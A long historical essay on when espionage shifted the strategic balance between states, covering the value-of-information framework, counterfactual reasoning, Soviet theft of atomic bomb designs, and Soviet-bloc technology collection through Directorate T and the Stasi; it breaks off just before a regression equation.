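# When espionage shifted the strategic balance between states

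## What it takes for a secret to shift the balance between states

Espionage means obtaining another party's secrets without its consent, by using human agents, intercepting messages or breaking into computers. Rulers have done it since antiquity. Bergien recounts in *Intelligence History* that in the nineteenth century it became the work of permanent government offices, which grew partly out of military general staffs and partly out of political police forces. The two world wars and the Cold War made these offices very large. In 1944, more than 10,000 people worked for Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre, and in the 1970s the American intelligence services had at least 200,000 full-time employees.

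All this effort produced secrets, but it did not necessarily change the strategic balance, which is the relative ability of states to win a war, deter one or get their way without one. A stolen weapon design shifts the balance only to the extent that the thief gains on the victim, which may take years. The balance can also shift for a week, without either side gaining weapons, when one state steals another's war plan.

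Secrets can come from human sources or from signals intelligence. A human source is a person with access who talks or copies documents. Signals intelligence is information from intercepted communications, some of which must first be deciphered. Senders protect messages with codes and ciphers. A code replaces whole words or phrases with groups of letters or numbers listed in a codebook that both ends hold. A cipher scrambles individual letters or digits by a rule, and the sender and receiver share the rule's current setting, called the key. Someone who can read the enemy's cipher gets the enemy's own words, sometimes within hours, until the key changes. A human source can report things that nobody transmitted, but may be mistaken, lying, or working for the other side.

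### From the secret to the outcome

However good a secret is, it shifts the balance between states only if someone obtains it, understands it, believes it, acts on it with sufficient means, and does so before the victim adapts. If each of these five steps had an 80% chance of success, independently of the others, all five would succeed only about one time in three.

Before the First Battle of Bull Run, in July 1861, the Confederate government received accurate intelligence and almost failed to act on it. The Confederates had 21,000 men under General Beauregard at Manassas Junction in Virginia and another 12,800 under General Johnston near Harpers Ferry. A Union army of nearly 36,000 was preparing to march on Manassas, and the Confederate government would let its two armies unite only if an attack was imminent. *Intelligence in War* (Elder, 2006) describes how Rose Greenhow, a member of a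 spy ring in Washington, sent word on 10 July that the Union army had orders to advance on the sixteenth. She was right, but President Davis still refused to move Johnston. On 16 July she reported that the army was leaving that day. Orders went out the same night, Johnston's men came by rail, and on the afternoon of 21 July they broke the Union right flank.

The Second World War supplies plenty of chains that broke. Hinsley (1992), in *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, goes through the record of Ultra, the Allied name for intelligence from high-grade enemy ciphers, above all those of Germany's Enigma machine. Bletchley Park was already producing decrypts in volume during the fighting in Norway and France in 1940, but the British had neither the expertise nor the secure procedures to make practical use of them. Early in 1941 decrypts about the German build-up against Greece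 might have shown that no force Britain could spare from the Middle East would stop the attack. British leaders, for various reasons, took no account of this. (The warnings that Stalin dismissed before the German invasion of June 1941 are the more famous failure of belief.)

Understanding can also fail because a report is ambiguous. General Norman Schwarzkopf, who led the coalition forces in the 1991 Gulf War, later complained to Congress about a report that a four-span bridge was "52% destroyed". The figure may have been accurate, but as the Marine Corps Gazette's *On Intelligence Part I* (2020) explains, it didn't show whether every span was half gone, in which case nothing could cross, or two spans were down and the rest still usable.

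Crete is the clearest case of having a secret without the means to exploit it. In May 1941 the defenders had full details of the German plan of attack in good time but still lost the island, although Hinsley thinks the decrypts made Germany's victory a Pyrrhic one.

The last factor is the victim's reaction, since changing a key or a codebook can close a source overnight. When German submarines returned to the North Atlantic convoy routes in the autumn of 1942, they were using an Enigma key that Bletchley Park could not read, and Allied shipping losses rose steeply until it broke the key in December. Japan changed its naval ciphers on 28 May 1942, a week before the Battle of Midway, but according to Elder this was too late to help. A victim can also adapt without suspecting a leak. In the second half of 1941, Italian decrypts guided British attacks on the ships supplying German and Italian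 forces in North Africa. Germany responded to the sinkings by sending more aircraft and some submarines to the Mediterranean, which neutralised the British island of Malta and, on Hinsley's account, cancelled out the value of the decrypts. Source protection, which means limiting the use of a secret so that the victim does not discover the leak, would not have prevented this, because the sinkings alone were enough to prompt the German response.

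### What a secret is worth

Decision theory has a simple formula for the value of information:

> value of information = expected result with the information − expected result without it

"Expected" here means the probability-weighted average over all possible outcomes. Ronald Howard worked out the idea in a 1966 paper that Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. If the information changes no decision, the two terms are equal and its value is zero. Gross's *Value of Information* gives the example of an investor who already plans to buy risky shares and then hears from an infallible expert that the market will rise. The investor still buys the same shares, and only a forecast of a flat or falling market would have been worth anything.

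In a hypothetical example of the formula, a defender can guard only one of two targets, and the enemy is equally likely to attack either. The defender wins 80% of the time if it guards the target that is attacked, and 20% of the time if it guards the other.

| What the defender knows | Chance of winning |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing, so it guesses | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50% |
| The target, from a source that is right 90% of the time | 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% |
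| The target, for certain | 80% |

So perfect information raises the chance of winning by 30 percentage points, and the fallible source raises it by 24. In general, the gain equals the source's accuracy minus one half, multiplied by the difference between the chances of winning in the right place and in the wrong place (here 0.8 − 0.2). That difference is zero for a fleet too weak to win at either target or strong enough to win from either position, so neither fleet gains anything from knowing where the enemy is going. And if the defender had already been 95% sure of the northern target, a report from the 90% source naming the southern one would not justify moving the fleet, because the north would still be the more likely target.

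Christopher Denzel, an intelligence officer, gets a similar result in his Marine Corps Gazette article from a game called Colonel Blotto. Two players each divide their troops among three fronts, the larger force wins each front, and whoever takes more fronts wins. Suppose one side has 100 units and places them 70, 20 and 10. An opponent who knows this can win with only 32 units by conceding the first front and sending 21 and 11 to the others. But against 99 units split evenly among the fronts, those 32 units cannot win a single front, whatever their commander knows. Denzel thinks this explains how the coalition won so easily in 1991 with such poor tactical intelligence.

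The value of a secret also depends on what it is about. Howard imagined a company bidding for a contract, uncertain of both its own costs (anywhere from 0 to 1) and the lowest rival bid (anywhere from 0 to 2). Without more information, its best bid is 1.25, for an average profit of 27/96. Learning its own costs exactly would add 1/96. Learning the rival's bid would add 27/96, doubling the profit, because the company could then control whether it won the contract. Howard remarked, facetiously, that this demonstrated the payoff in industrial espionage.

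These calculations all assume that the other side keeps behaving as before. Gross notes that information never has negative value for someone making a single decision against chance. It can have negative value against an opponent who responds. An attacker who discovers that the defender is reading its messages can put the wrong target in them, and a defender who still trusts them will win 20% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Information can also hurt a player when nobody is deceived. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) proves that in practically any game a little more information can leave a player worse off, unless one restricts in advance what else about the game may change.

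### Taking the secret away

In a real case, nobody can observe the second term of the formula, which is what would probably have happened without the secret. Historians have often disliked such counterfactuals, and A. J. P. Taylor thought they should never speculate about what did not happen. Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, replies in effect that they have little choice. The only other way to test a cause is to compare real cases that are alike in every respect that matters except the suspected cause, and wars are not that similar.

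Fearon stresses that a good counterfactual must meet a condition the philosopher Nelson Goodman called "cotenability", meaning that the imagined change must be compatible with the facts the argument leaves in place. If removing the secret would also have changed other things that affected the result, the argument must include those changes too.

Greenhow's second message probably mattered at Bull Run, but the case for it is weaker than the sequence of events suggests. The Union army set out on the 16th and attacked on the 21st, and Elder has Johnston's reinforcements reaching Manassas Junction only the night before the battle. Without the message, they might have arrived a day or two later, leaving Beauregard to fight alone. But an army of 36,000 on a 20-mile march is hard to hide, and Confederate scouts could have raised the alarm nearly as soon. Elder also credits the spy ring with allowing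 the Confederates to keep their forces divided so that they could cover the Shenandoah Valley too. Without the ring, they might have united the two armies earlier and not needed a last-minute warning.

Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, worries about "counterfactuals of convenience", which people build to support a conclusion they already hold. He recommends starting from a small, easily imagined change, predicting only a short way ahead, testing the result against rival counterfactuals, and allowing for people's reactions that would return history to its original course. By that standard, asking who would have won at Bull Run is reasonable. Elder's suggestion, taken from the historian Stephen Sears, that a Union victory there might have ended the rebellion in its first year is much harder to defend.

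The allowance for reactions is probably the most important of Levy's rules when judging espionage. A government without a particular secret usually has other sources, such as prisoners, captured documents, air photographs and other agents, and if these are not enough it can often spend more on ships or troops. The fair comparison is therefore with the next-best source. In the two-target example, a defender whose scouts already pick the right target 80% of the time wins 68% of its battles. A perfect spy would raise that by 12 percentage points, compared with 30 if the defender had been guessing blindly.

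### Four grades of effect

With the counterfactual in hand, one can place a case on a rough scale.

| Effect of the secret | What would probably have happened without it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changed the outcome | A different result | Greenhow's second message, if no scout would have given the alarm in time |
| Changed the date or cost | The same result, at another time or price | The decrypts before Crete |
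| Gave an advantage that nobody used | The same result, though the holder had a real chance to do better | The decrypts about the German build-up against Greece |
| Had no visible effect | The same result, with no sign of a missed chance | Ultra in the Battle of Britain, where Hinsley finds "no substance" in claims that it helped |

Only the top grade counts as decisive, meaning that without the secret the outcome itself would probably have been different, not just when it came or what it took to achieve. A decisive secret need not be sufficient. Elder argues that intelligence decided five battles from Bull Run to the Six-Day War of 1967, but grants that force won all of them. Nor is it enough for a secret to be necessary. The railway to Manassas was probably necessary to the result at Bull Run too, and Fearon points out that almost any accident, even the length of Cleopatra's nose, passes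 that test if one looks far enough back. A decisive secret must also have made the result a good deal more likely than it would otherwise have been.

The grade depends on the outcome in question. General Auchinleck, the British commander in the Middle East, believed that without Ultra the German general Erwin Rommel would certainly have reached Cairo in the summer of 1942, which would put Ultra in the top grade for that campaign. Hinsley's view of the war as a whole would put it one grade lower. The British Academy records that he considered intelligence a "war-shortener" and not a "war winner".

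The bottom grade includes the word "visible" because secrecy hides effects as well as sources. Ultra remained secret until the 1970s, so the standard histories written before then credited its results to other causes, and a careful reader in 1960 would have had to conclude that it had no effect.

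## How stolen designs shortened the Soviet path to the atomic bomb

The Soviet Union's use of stolen atomic secrets stayed hidden even longer than Ultra did. The country tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the American attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The bomb's chief designer, Yulii Khariton, told a Russian newspaper in 1992 that it was a replica of an American one. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001) explains that until then only a small group of top managers had known what the spies contributed.

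The Soviet Union used a stolen design to build a working atomic bomb. How much the theft shifted the strategic balance depends on how much longer the Soviet Union would have needed without it. The design was the smaller part of the work required to build a bomb.

An atomic bomb needs a fuel that can sustain a chain reaction, in which each atom that splits releases neutrons that split others. Uranium-235 and plutonium both work. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium, and separating it takes enormous factories because it is chemically identical to the rest. Plutonium forms when ordinary uranium sits in a nuclear reactor, and chemists can then extract it. A uranium bomb is fairly easy to design, since an explosive can fire one piece of uranium down a gun barrel into another. A plutonium bomb needs implosion, in which shaped explosive charges called lenses squeeze a ball of plutonium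 evenly from all sides while a small device called the initiator supplies the first neutrons. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, notes that the American uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and produced fewer bombs. Knowing that plutonium would work was therefore very useful to a poorer country.

### What the spies passed

Ord gives a dated list of the most important items, which mostly follows Richard Rhodes's 1995 history *Dark Sun*. With corrections from other research, it looks like this:

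| When | What Moscow learned | Probable source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 1941 | Summary of Britain's MAUD report on a uranium bomb | John Cairncross, Donald Maclean or both |
| Early 1942 | Britain, the United States and Germany were all working on a bomb | Several agents |
| March 1943 | Reactors could run on natural uranium and make plutonium for a bomb | Agents in Britain, perhaps Klaus Fuchs |
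| Late 1944 to March 1945 | The idea of implosion | Theodore Hall, then others |
| February 1945 | Britain and the United States were buying up the world's uranium | Probably Maclean |
| By October 1945 | The detailed design of the plutonium bomb, with its lenses and initiator | Fuchs, with David Greenglass and probably George Koval |

MAUD was the British committee on the bomb. Its report of July 1941 estimated that 10 kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for one. Moscow had a summary about as early as American scientists did, because the head of the American programme had filed his copy away without showing it to them. Shamberg credits the leak to Maclean, a British diplomat. OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project (1940-1945)*, a history from the US Department of Energy, thinks the first word more likely came from Cairncross, private secretary to a minister who saw some of the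 committee's discussions, with Maclean reporting at about the same time. (Cairncross denied it in 1993. Both men belonged to the group of Soviet agents known as the Cambridge Five.)

The source of the plutonium news is even less certain. Ord names Fuchs, but with a question mark. Fuchs was a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain and offered his services to Soviet intelligence in late 1941. OSTI mentions another source in Britain at the time, code-named ERIC. Historians have since identified ERIC as Engelbert Broda, an Austrian scientist at Cambridge, where a British team was studying reactors.

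Most of the later material came from Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory in New Mexico. Fuchs arrived there in August 1944 and supplied the fullest account of the bomb. Greenglass, an army machinist, worked on the explosive lenses. Hall was a 19-year-old physicist whose role became public only in the mid-1990s, when the United States released its decrypts of wartime Soviet telegrams. In his table, Ord dates the news of implosion to March 1945 and leaves the source blank, but his list of spies has Hall describing it in October 1944. OSTI puts Hall's first contact in November. The information probably reached the Soviet physicists in March 1945.

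Ord also lists Koval but leaves him out of the table. Soviet military intelligence recruited Koval, an American, while he was living in the Soviet Union. He became a radiation officer at Oak Ridge, the uranium separation site in Tennessee, and later at Dayton, Ohio, where the project made polonium for the initiators. Ord does not mention Oscar Seborer, an engineer whom the historians Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes identified in 2019 as a fourth spy at Los Alamos. Seborer worked in the part of the laboratory that dealt with explosives and firing circuits, but nobody outside the Russian archives knows what he handed over.

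"Perseus" should probably come off Ord's list of spies. Ord credits this unknown physicist with passing 237 abstracts and summaries of American research papers in the spring of 1943. OSTI describes a much less important PERSEUS (earlier FOGEL), who worked on the fringes of the project and turned down a job at Los Alamos. People sometimes confused this agent with Hall before they knew Hall's name. Later research using notes from the KGB's files suggests he was Russell McNutt, an engineer at the company that designed one of the Oak Ridge plants. The historian Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, says that the physicist Perseus could be a hoax, a mistranslation or a real spy. Even if he didn't exist, the abstracts may be genuine.

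The Soviet project received a lot of stolen material, whoever sent it. In September 1944 its scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, mentioned a new batch of about 3,000 pages. A physicist who joined the intelligence service's atomic department after the war found about 10,000 pages in its safes.

### What Kurchatov did with the material

The first report had little effect because Stalin thought the reported British bomb project was disinformation, meant to draw scarce Soviet resources away from the war. The government did not set up its own project until February 1943, and it stayed small. In April 1944 Kurchatov's laboratory in Moscow had 74 employees, 25 of them scientists.

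A spy could help a group of that size most by telling it what to work on. On 22 March 1943 Kurchatov wrote a secret note, by hand and in a single copy, about the element now called plutonium. He wrote that if it behaved like uranium-235, one could make it in a "uranium boiler" and use it in a bomb. He treated the stolen claim as a hypothesis to test. That same year he made producing plutonium the laboratory's main task.

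Kurchatov also used the documents to check his own teams' work. According to a story that circulated among Soviet nuclear scientists, theorists would bring him a new formula, and he would compare it with a paper from his safe, then tell them it was wrong and to try again. The story may be exaggerated, but using the documents this way makes sense, because a physicist who knows a calculation is wrong can look for the mistake immediately instead of discovering it a year later in a failed experiment.

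The documents could also be wrong, and Kurchatov feared from the start that some had been fabricated to mislead Soviet scientists. They could find out only by redoing the work. Shamberg quotes Khariton and a colleague as saying that it took many experiments and calculations to establish that the American bomb design was authentic.

There were other reasons to repeat everything. Most of the scientists could not know that the answers came from spies, so they needed evidence of their own. Building a reactor from a description also still required purifying the uranium and graphite, measuring how they behaved and training people to run it. Fear was another reason. Lavrentii Beria, the secret police chief who ran the project from August 1945, reportedly kept a list of who would receive which medal if the test succeeded, and who would face execution or prison if it failed.

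Under those conditions, a design that had already exploded was very attractive. Khariton later said that any other choice for the first test would have been "flippant". The theft therefore saved the Soviet Union time and made its first test more likely to succeed. If the test had failed, the country would have lost scarce plutonium and probably several of the people who knew how to make more.

### The secret that a bomb was feasible

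One important secret, that an atomic bomb would work, contained no technical detail. Before 1945, governments did not know whether a bomb would take years or decades, or whether they could afford it. Ord compares their position to an auction in which every bidder pays but only those who bid enough get the prize. Suppose a government values a bomb at 100, expects the project to cost 40, and puts the chance of success at 30%. The expected net value is 0.3 × 100 − 40 = −10, so it doesn't start. If it learns that the bomb will work, the expected net value becomes 100 − 40 = 60, and it should start at once.

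Spies reported that Britain and the United States believed an atomic bomb was feasible, which helped persuade Moscow to begin its own project. The bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, reported in newspapers, gave the proof that spies could not have supplied beforehand. Two weeks later Stalin signed the decree that gave the Soviet project almost unlimited powers.

Wellerstein explains that better-informed generals such as Leslie Groves, who had run the American project, expected secrecy to delay other countries' bombs. They knew that other countries could find the physics for themselves, but thought the many industrial tricks would be slow and expensive to reinvent. Some American scientists disagreed, arguing in the late 1940s that feasibility had been the only real secret and there was nothing left to protect. The Soviet record mostly supports Groves. After Hiroshima settled the Soviet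 decision to build a bomb, working out how to make the fuel took most of four years.

The United States also made a good deal of information public. On 12 August 1945 it published the Smyth Report, which described isotope separation, reactors and plutonium production, but not implosion. The authorities had meant to leave out reactor poisoning, in which a by-product absorbs neutrons and can shut a reactor down, but the first edition included a sentence about it. They removed the sentence from the second edition. Soviet readers compared the two editions line by line, noticed the omission and realised that the problem must be important.

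### Uranium and the critical path

Wellerstein points out that most of the effort in building a bomb goes into producing the fissile material, the uranium-235 or plutonium that explodes. He adds that the Soviets had some stolen information on how to produce it but had to work out most of the process themselves. They also had very little uranium to start with. Gordin reports in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that Groves had arranged for an Anglo-American trust to control 97% of the world's known supply. Rich ore was at least 50% uranium, but the Soviet Union often had to use ore with only 1 or 2%.

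*German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Oleynikov, 2000) reports that Kurchatov's laboratory had access to seven tons of uranium oxide in May 1945, but that its first experimental reactor would need 46 tons of uranium and the first plutonium production reactor another 150.

The uranium the project lacked came from Germany. Khariton and another physicist, Isaak Kikoin, went to Berlin that month and learned from a company's records that several hundred tons had gone to an unknown address. Soviet counterintelligence arrested and interrogated a manager, who named a town called Neustadt. The Soviet zone had about ten Neustadts, and in the last one they tried, Neustadt am Glewe, they found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide in a leather tannery. Another search team found nearly 100 tons at a factory north of Berlin. Kurchatov put the total from Germany at 300 tons and thought it saved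 the project a year. The Soviets took this uranium as war booty rather than through espionage, and drawings from Los Alamos could not have replaced it.

How this year combines with whatever time the spies saved depends on the project's critical path, the slowest chain of necessary steps, which alone sets the finishing date. In an invented example, a country needs both a design and material for a bomb and works on them at the same time. Stealing the design cuts the design work from five years to three, and capturing uranium cuts the time for the material from five years to four.

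| What the country obtains | Design (years) | Material (years) | Bomb ready after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 5 | 5 | 5 years |
| The stolen design only | 3 | 5 | 5 years |
| The captured uranium only | 5 | 4 | 5 years |
| Both | 3 | 4 | 4 years |

Suppose a country needs five years to design a bomb, and stolen designs cut that to three. If the material takes four years, the theft brings the bomb forward by only one year, because the country still has to wait for the material. If the material takes five years, the theft saves nothing. Cutting the material time from five years to four also saves nothing without the theft, because the design still takes five. Together the two save one year, which can't be credited to either one alone and shouldn't be counted twice.

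The Soviet timetable suggests that producing plutonium took longer than designing the bomb. A June 1946 decree required the designers to have experimental models ready by September 1947, but the production reactor did not start working until mid-1948, and the first plutonium metal was not ready until mid-1949. The test followed within months. Finishing the design a year earlier would therefore not have brought the test forward.

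Plutonium production was the last part of the Soviet project to finish, which raises the relative value of the 1943 reports on reactors and plutonium. The implosion drawings, which made the spies famous, were still useful, because without them the designers might have finished after the plutonium was ready.

### How much time the theft saved

Most published estimates of the time saved fall between one and two years. Rhodes suggests two years, chiefly because the Soviets learned of the plutonium route in March 1943 instead of August 1945. OSTI estimates at least 12 to 18 months. According to Russian publications cited by Shamberg, copying the American design saved a year.

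Rhodes's argument probably gives espionage too much credit. Learning something 29 months earlier would have saved the Soviets 29 months only if they could act on it at full speed, and until the summer of 1945 Kurchatov had few people and hardly any uranium. The argument also assumes that Soviet physicists would not have thought of plutonium themselves. They might well have, since an American team had published its discovery of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium, in 1940.

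Wellerstein doubts that anyone can quantify the time the Soviets saved through espionage, because they redid all the work independently. A physicist who confirms a stolen result cannot easily say how long finding it unaided would have taken.

The American drawings saved the Soviets at most about 25 months, the time between the test of the copied bomb in 1949 and the test of a better bomb of Soviet design on 24 September 1951. The later bomb yielded 38 kilotons, nearly twice as much as the copy. The real saving was probably smaller, since the copy had priority until 1949 and a team without it would have put everybody on the Soviet design. However, the designers of the 1951 bomb might have taken longer if they hadn't learned from the copy and its test. The estimate also excludes any time that the spies' reports saved on reactors.

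In 1948 the main Soviet separation plant could enrich uranium to only 75% uranium-235, but the bomb needed 94%. A second plant had to do the rest of the enrichment, and according to Shamberg the product went into a bomb tested in 1951. If the Soviet Union had relied on uranium alone, it would therefore have built its first bomb about two years later than it did. But it would have had no reason to keep relying on uranium alone after August 1945, when the Smyth Report described how to make plutonium.

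American forecasts of the first Soviet bomb were wrong by nearly four years. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, recounts that the CIA named mid-1953 as the most probable date and repeated this on 24 August 1949, five days before the test. The analysts assumed that spying had brought Moscow no benefit, but their larger mistake was about uranium, so the gap does not measure the value of espionage. A source at a chemical works in eastern Germany had reported shipments of very pure calcium, enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts instead trusted pre-war geological surveys, which implied that the Soviets could not have the ore.

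Other forecasts are more useful for estimating how much time espionage saved. In October 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard told Congress that the Soviets might need six years. Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, two physicists from the wartime project, estimated five in 1946. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee expected a bomb by January 1951. None of these forecasts allowed for time saved by espionage, and their dates fell between about 16 months and a little over two years after the first Soviet test in August 1949. This is weak evidence, because a forecast can be right by luck, but it agrees with the historians' estimates. A saving of a year to 18 months is easier to defend than one of two years.

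### What an earlier bomb changed

The stolen designs gave the Soviet Union the atomic bomb sooner, but it would very likely have built one by about 1951 without them. Stalin had the physicists he needed and was willing to sacrifice whatever the project required. Even without the spies, American planners would have been wrong to expect their monopoly to last until well into the 1950s.

The United States kept its nuclear superiority after losing its monopoly. At the end of 1950 it had 298 bombs and the Soviet Union had five. Delaying the Soviet bomb by a year or two would have changed that ratio little. The theft had a larger effect only if the Soviet bomb changed events between 1949 and 1951.

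The Korean War is the most obvious possible consequence of the Soviet Union getting the bomb early. North Korea attacked the South in June 1950 with Stalin's approval and Soviet weapons, less than a year after the first Soviet nuclear test. Haynes and Klehr argued in their 1999 book *Venona* that Stalin, who rarely took risks, would probably not have agreed without a bomb, for fear that the United States would threaten to use its own. By the usual estimates, he would not have had one by June 1950 without the spies. If Haynes and Klehr are right, atomic espionage helped cause a war that killed millions of people.

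The Soviet bomb may have made Stalin bolder about backing a North Korean attack on South Korea, but it probably did not decide him. In April 1950 he told the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, that the Americans seemed less inclined to intervene, and he mentioned the bomb as one reason. He spoke first, though, of the Communist victory in China and his new alliance with its government. The timing also suggests that other factors mattered more. In late September 1949, almost four weeks after the first Soviet nuclear test, the Soviet leadership turned down Kim's request to attack. Stalin changed his mind around the end of January 1950. By then he still had only a handful of bombs at most, but the Communists had taken power in Beijing and the US Secretary of State had publicly left South Korea outside the American defence line in Asia.

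The theft saved the Soviet Union a year or so on the atomic bomb, but its discovery also hastened American work on the much more powerful hydrogen bomb. Fuchs confessed in January 1950. Four days after he signed his statement, President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue, and six weeks after that he ordered an all-out programme. Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, are unsure whether Fuchs affected the first order but think he definitely influenced the second.

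### The hydrogen bomb

Fuchs had also passed on secrets about the hydrogen bomb, but they described a design that could not work. A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusion, in which light atoms join at enormous temperatures. In the "classical Super", the design Los Alamos favoured in 1946, an atomic bomb would heat one end of a long cylinder of liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and the fusion reaction would spread along it. Calculations in 1950 showed that heat would escape faster than the reaction could supply it. In 1951, long after Fuchs had left Los Alamos, Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam devised the design that succeeded. It uses radiation from an atomic bomb to compress all the fusion fuel before it burns.

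Bethe concluded in a secret 1952 history that nearly everything Fuchs could have known about the hydrogen bomb was wrong, and that a Soviet programme based on it would have failed in the same way. Wellerstein (2013), in *The Spy, the Human Computer, and the H-bomb*, examines a design by Fuchs and the mathematician John von Neumann that Fuchs gave to the Soviets in 1948, and that Russia has since published. The design complicates Bethe's conclusion because it used radiation to compress a little fuel, though only as a better way to ignite the classical Super. Wellerstein agrees that it would not have led the Soviets to the right design.

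The first true Soviet hydrogen bomb exploded in 1955, three years after the first American one. Hirsch and Mathews suggest that the Soviets may have found the key idea in the fallout from the American test, whose mix of isotopes would reveal that the fuel had been strongly compressed. Bethe thought this quite possible, and British scientists did learn the principle from the debris of the 1955 Soviet test. For the Soviets, however, it remains only a possibility. Andrei Sakharov, one of the bomb's main designers, recalled collecting fresh snow to analyse after the American test, but a chemist accidentally poured the concentrated sample down the drain.

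The 1948 documents persuaded Kurchatov and a senior colleague to propose a full hydrogen bomb programme before the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb and before the United States had committed to building a hydrogen bomb. Wellerstein can't say whether the information saved any time on the design, but he thinks it convinced the Soviet leadership that the Americans were making serious progress and that the work was worth starting. The leadership was wrong about American progress, but the programme it started eventually produced a working design.

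## What the Soviet bloc gained from stealing Western technology

The atomic spies helped the Soviet Union with a single weapon. By the 1970s it and its allies were stealing technology of almost every kind, from fighter radar to polyester fibre, and the work had become routine, with order forms, budgets and annual reports. Some of that paperwork later reached the West, so the gains are easier to measure than those from atomic espionage.

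### How the ordering system worked

In 1970 the Soviet leadership set up Directorate T, a KGB department for stealing science and technology. Its officers abroad made up "Line X". A 1985 white paper from the US Office of the Secretary of Defense, *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology*, put Directorate T at about 1,000 officers, nearly 300 of them abroad.

Officers collecting Western technology for the Soviet Union mostly worked from a list of requests. Designers in twelve defence industries sent these requests to the Military Industrial Commission, or VPK, which set priorities and maximum prices, then divided the requests among the KGB, military intelligence, the foreign trade ministry and other collectors, including the East European intelligence services. One request from the 1970s was for technical documents on the IBM 370 computer. Another, which three ministries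 shared, was for a memory for a cruise missile's computer. Every year the ministries evaluated what they had received, and the VPK added up the savings.

Western governments knew little about this until 1981. That year Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB engineer who evaluated Line X's material, began supplying its files to French intelligence, which code-named him Farewell. According to Weiss's *Duping the Soviets*, he supplied 4,000 documents, which named more than 200 Line X officers and gave over 100 leads to their recruits. Weiss, who read the documents as a member of President Reagan's National Security Council staff, reports that Line X had met two-thirds to three-quarters of its requests.

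According to the white paper, only about a third of VPK requests were met each year, in whole or in part. Both figures could be right, because unmet requests stayed on the list. If collectors filled a third of the outstanding requests every year, they would have filled about 70% of the original list after three years.

By the early 1980s the Soviet Union was acquiring about 100,000 Western documents and 6,000 to 10,000 pieces of equipment a year. Not all of this came from espionage. About 90% of the documents were unclassified, and many came from conferences, commercial databases and the American space agency. Soviet military research used roughly half of the equipment and a fifth of the documents.

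### What the claimed savings are worth

Soviet ministries claimed to have saved about 400 million roubles in 1980 from only part of the stolen material. In their most impressive single claim, they estimated that documents on the radar of the American F-18 fighter had saved five years of development, as well as work that would have cost $55 million in the United States.

There are good reasons to doubt these numbers. The Office of the Secretary of Defense admits that Soviet managers tended to inflate savings to look important, though it still calls the estimates conservative and notes that they omit capital costs. The Reagan administration also had an interest in a large figure, because it was arguing for tighter export controls. The white paper names no author, but Gates, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, hinted in *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates* that it came from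 his agency, telling the recipient that the graphics and style might look familiar.

Even if the savings were real, they don't show that the programme paid for itself. The VPK set aside about 500 million roubles a year to buy Western equipment and documents, more than the 400 million it claimed to have saved in 1980. The comparison is rough, because the collectors may not have spent the whole fund and the savings cover only some of what they obtained. If the programme was worth the money, that was probably because it improved weapons.

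The white paper also claims that over 5,000 military research projects a year benefited. For most, Western material raised the project's "technical level", a phrase that could describe a large or a very small improvement. Only about a hundred projects a year changed their technical approach because of the material, and several hundred more began because of it. Stolen documents could cut two years from an advanced research project and up to five from an early one, yet the time needed to field a new weapon stayed about the same. As with the atomic bomb, research was apparently not the slowest step. The white paper identifies the Soviet weakness as engineering, specifically turning advanced devices into products that factories could make in quantity.

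### Did the CIA blow up a pipeline?

Vetrov's documents also listed what Line X still wanted. In January 1982 Weiss suggested to William Casey, the CIA's director, that the United States supply doctored versions of some of these items that would look genuine but fail later. He thought the plan would work even if a double agent exposed it, because the KGB would then distrust everything it had stolen. Casey liked the idea. According to Weiss, rigged computer chips got into Soviet military equipment, and defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory.

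The most famous story about this operation is that doctored control software caused a huge explosion on a Siberian gas pipeline in 1982. Thomas Reed, who had served on Reagan's National Security Council staff, told it in his 2004 memoir *At the Abyss*. The columnist William Safire publicised it that February in a column that also ran in the Taipei Times (2004). Weiss supports part of the story, confirming that a sabotage programme existed and that it reached a gas pipeline.

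But sabotaged software probably didn't cause an explosion, although the sabotage programme itself was probably real. Weiss, who thought of the plan, wrote in 1996 only that "flawed turbines" were installed on the pipeline. He mentioned neither software nor an explosion, though secrecy rules may have limited what he could say. Safire had worked with Weiss in the Nixon administration, so his column is hardly independent confirmation. The CIA would also have had less than a year after Weiss met Casey to write the software, get the KGB to steal it and wait for Soviet engineers to install it. Vasily Pchelintsev, a former KGB officer from the region, said in 2004 that the only explosion he knew of from that time came from poor construction.

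The damage from Vetrov's list of names is more certain. Allied governments expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet intelligence officers and their sources. Weiss believes that Soviet technology collection never recovered, though East German records suggest that the bloc as a whole recovered quite well. East Germany's foreign intelligence service took in 7,727 scientific and technical items in 1982 and 15,658 in 1988.

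### Measuring the gain in East Germany

Those records belonged to the Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, and they allow a much better test than the VPK's savings figures. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020), Glitz and Meyersson used them to study total factor productivity (TFP), the output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. Economists treat TFP as a rough measure of technology. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without espionage the ratio of East German to West German TFP would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War.

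The Stasi's database lists 189,725 items, nearly all from 1970 to 1989, with the date, the source and a few keywords for each. Glitz and Meyersson (2017), in a draft with the same title, explain how they took the 2,000 commonest keywords and matched them to 16 industries where they could. "Microelectronics", for example, counts towards computers and electronics. This placed 151,627 items in at least one industry. They then compared the inflow for each industry with the gap between West and East German TFP, using this regression:

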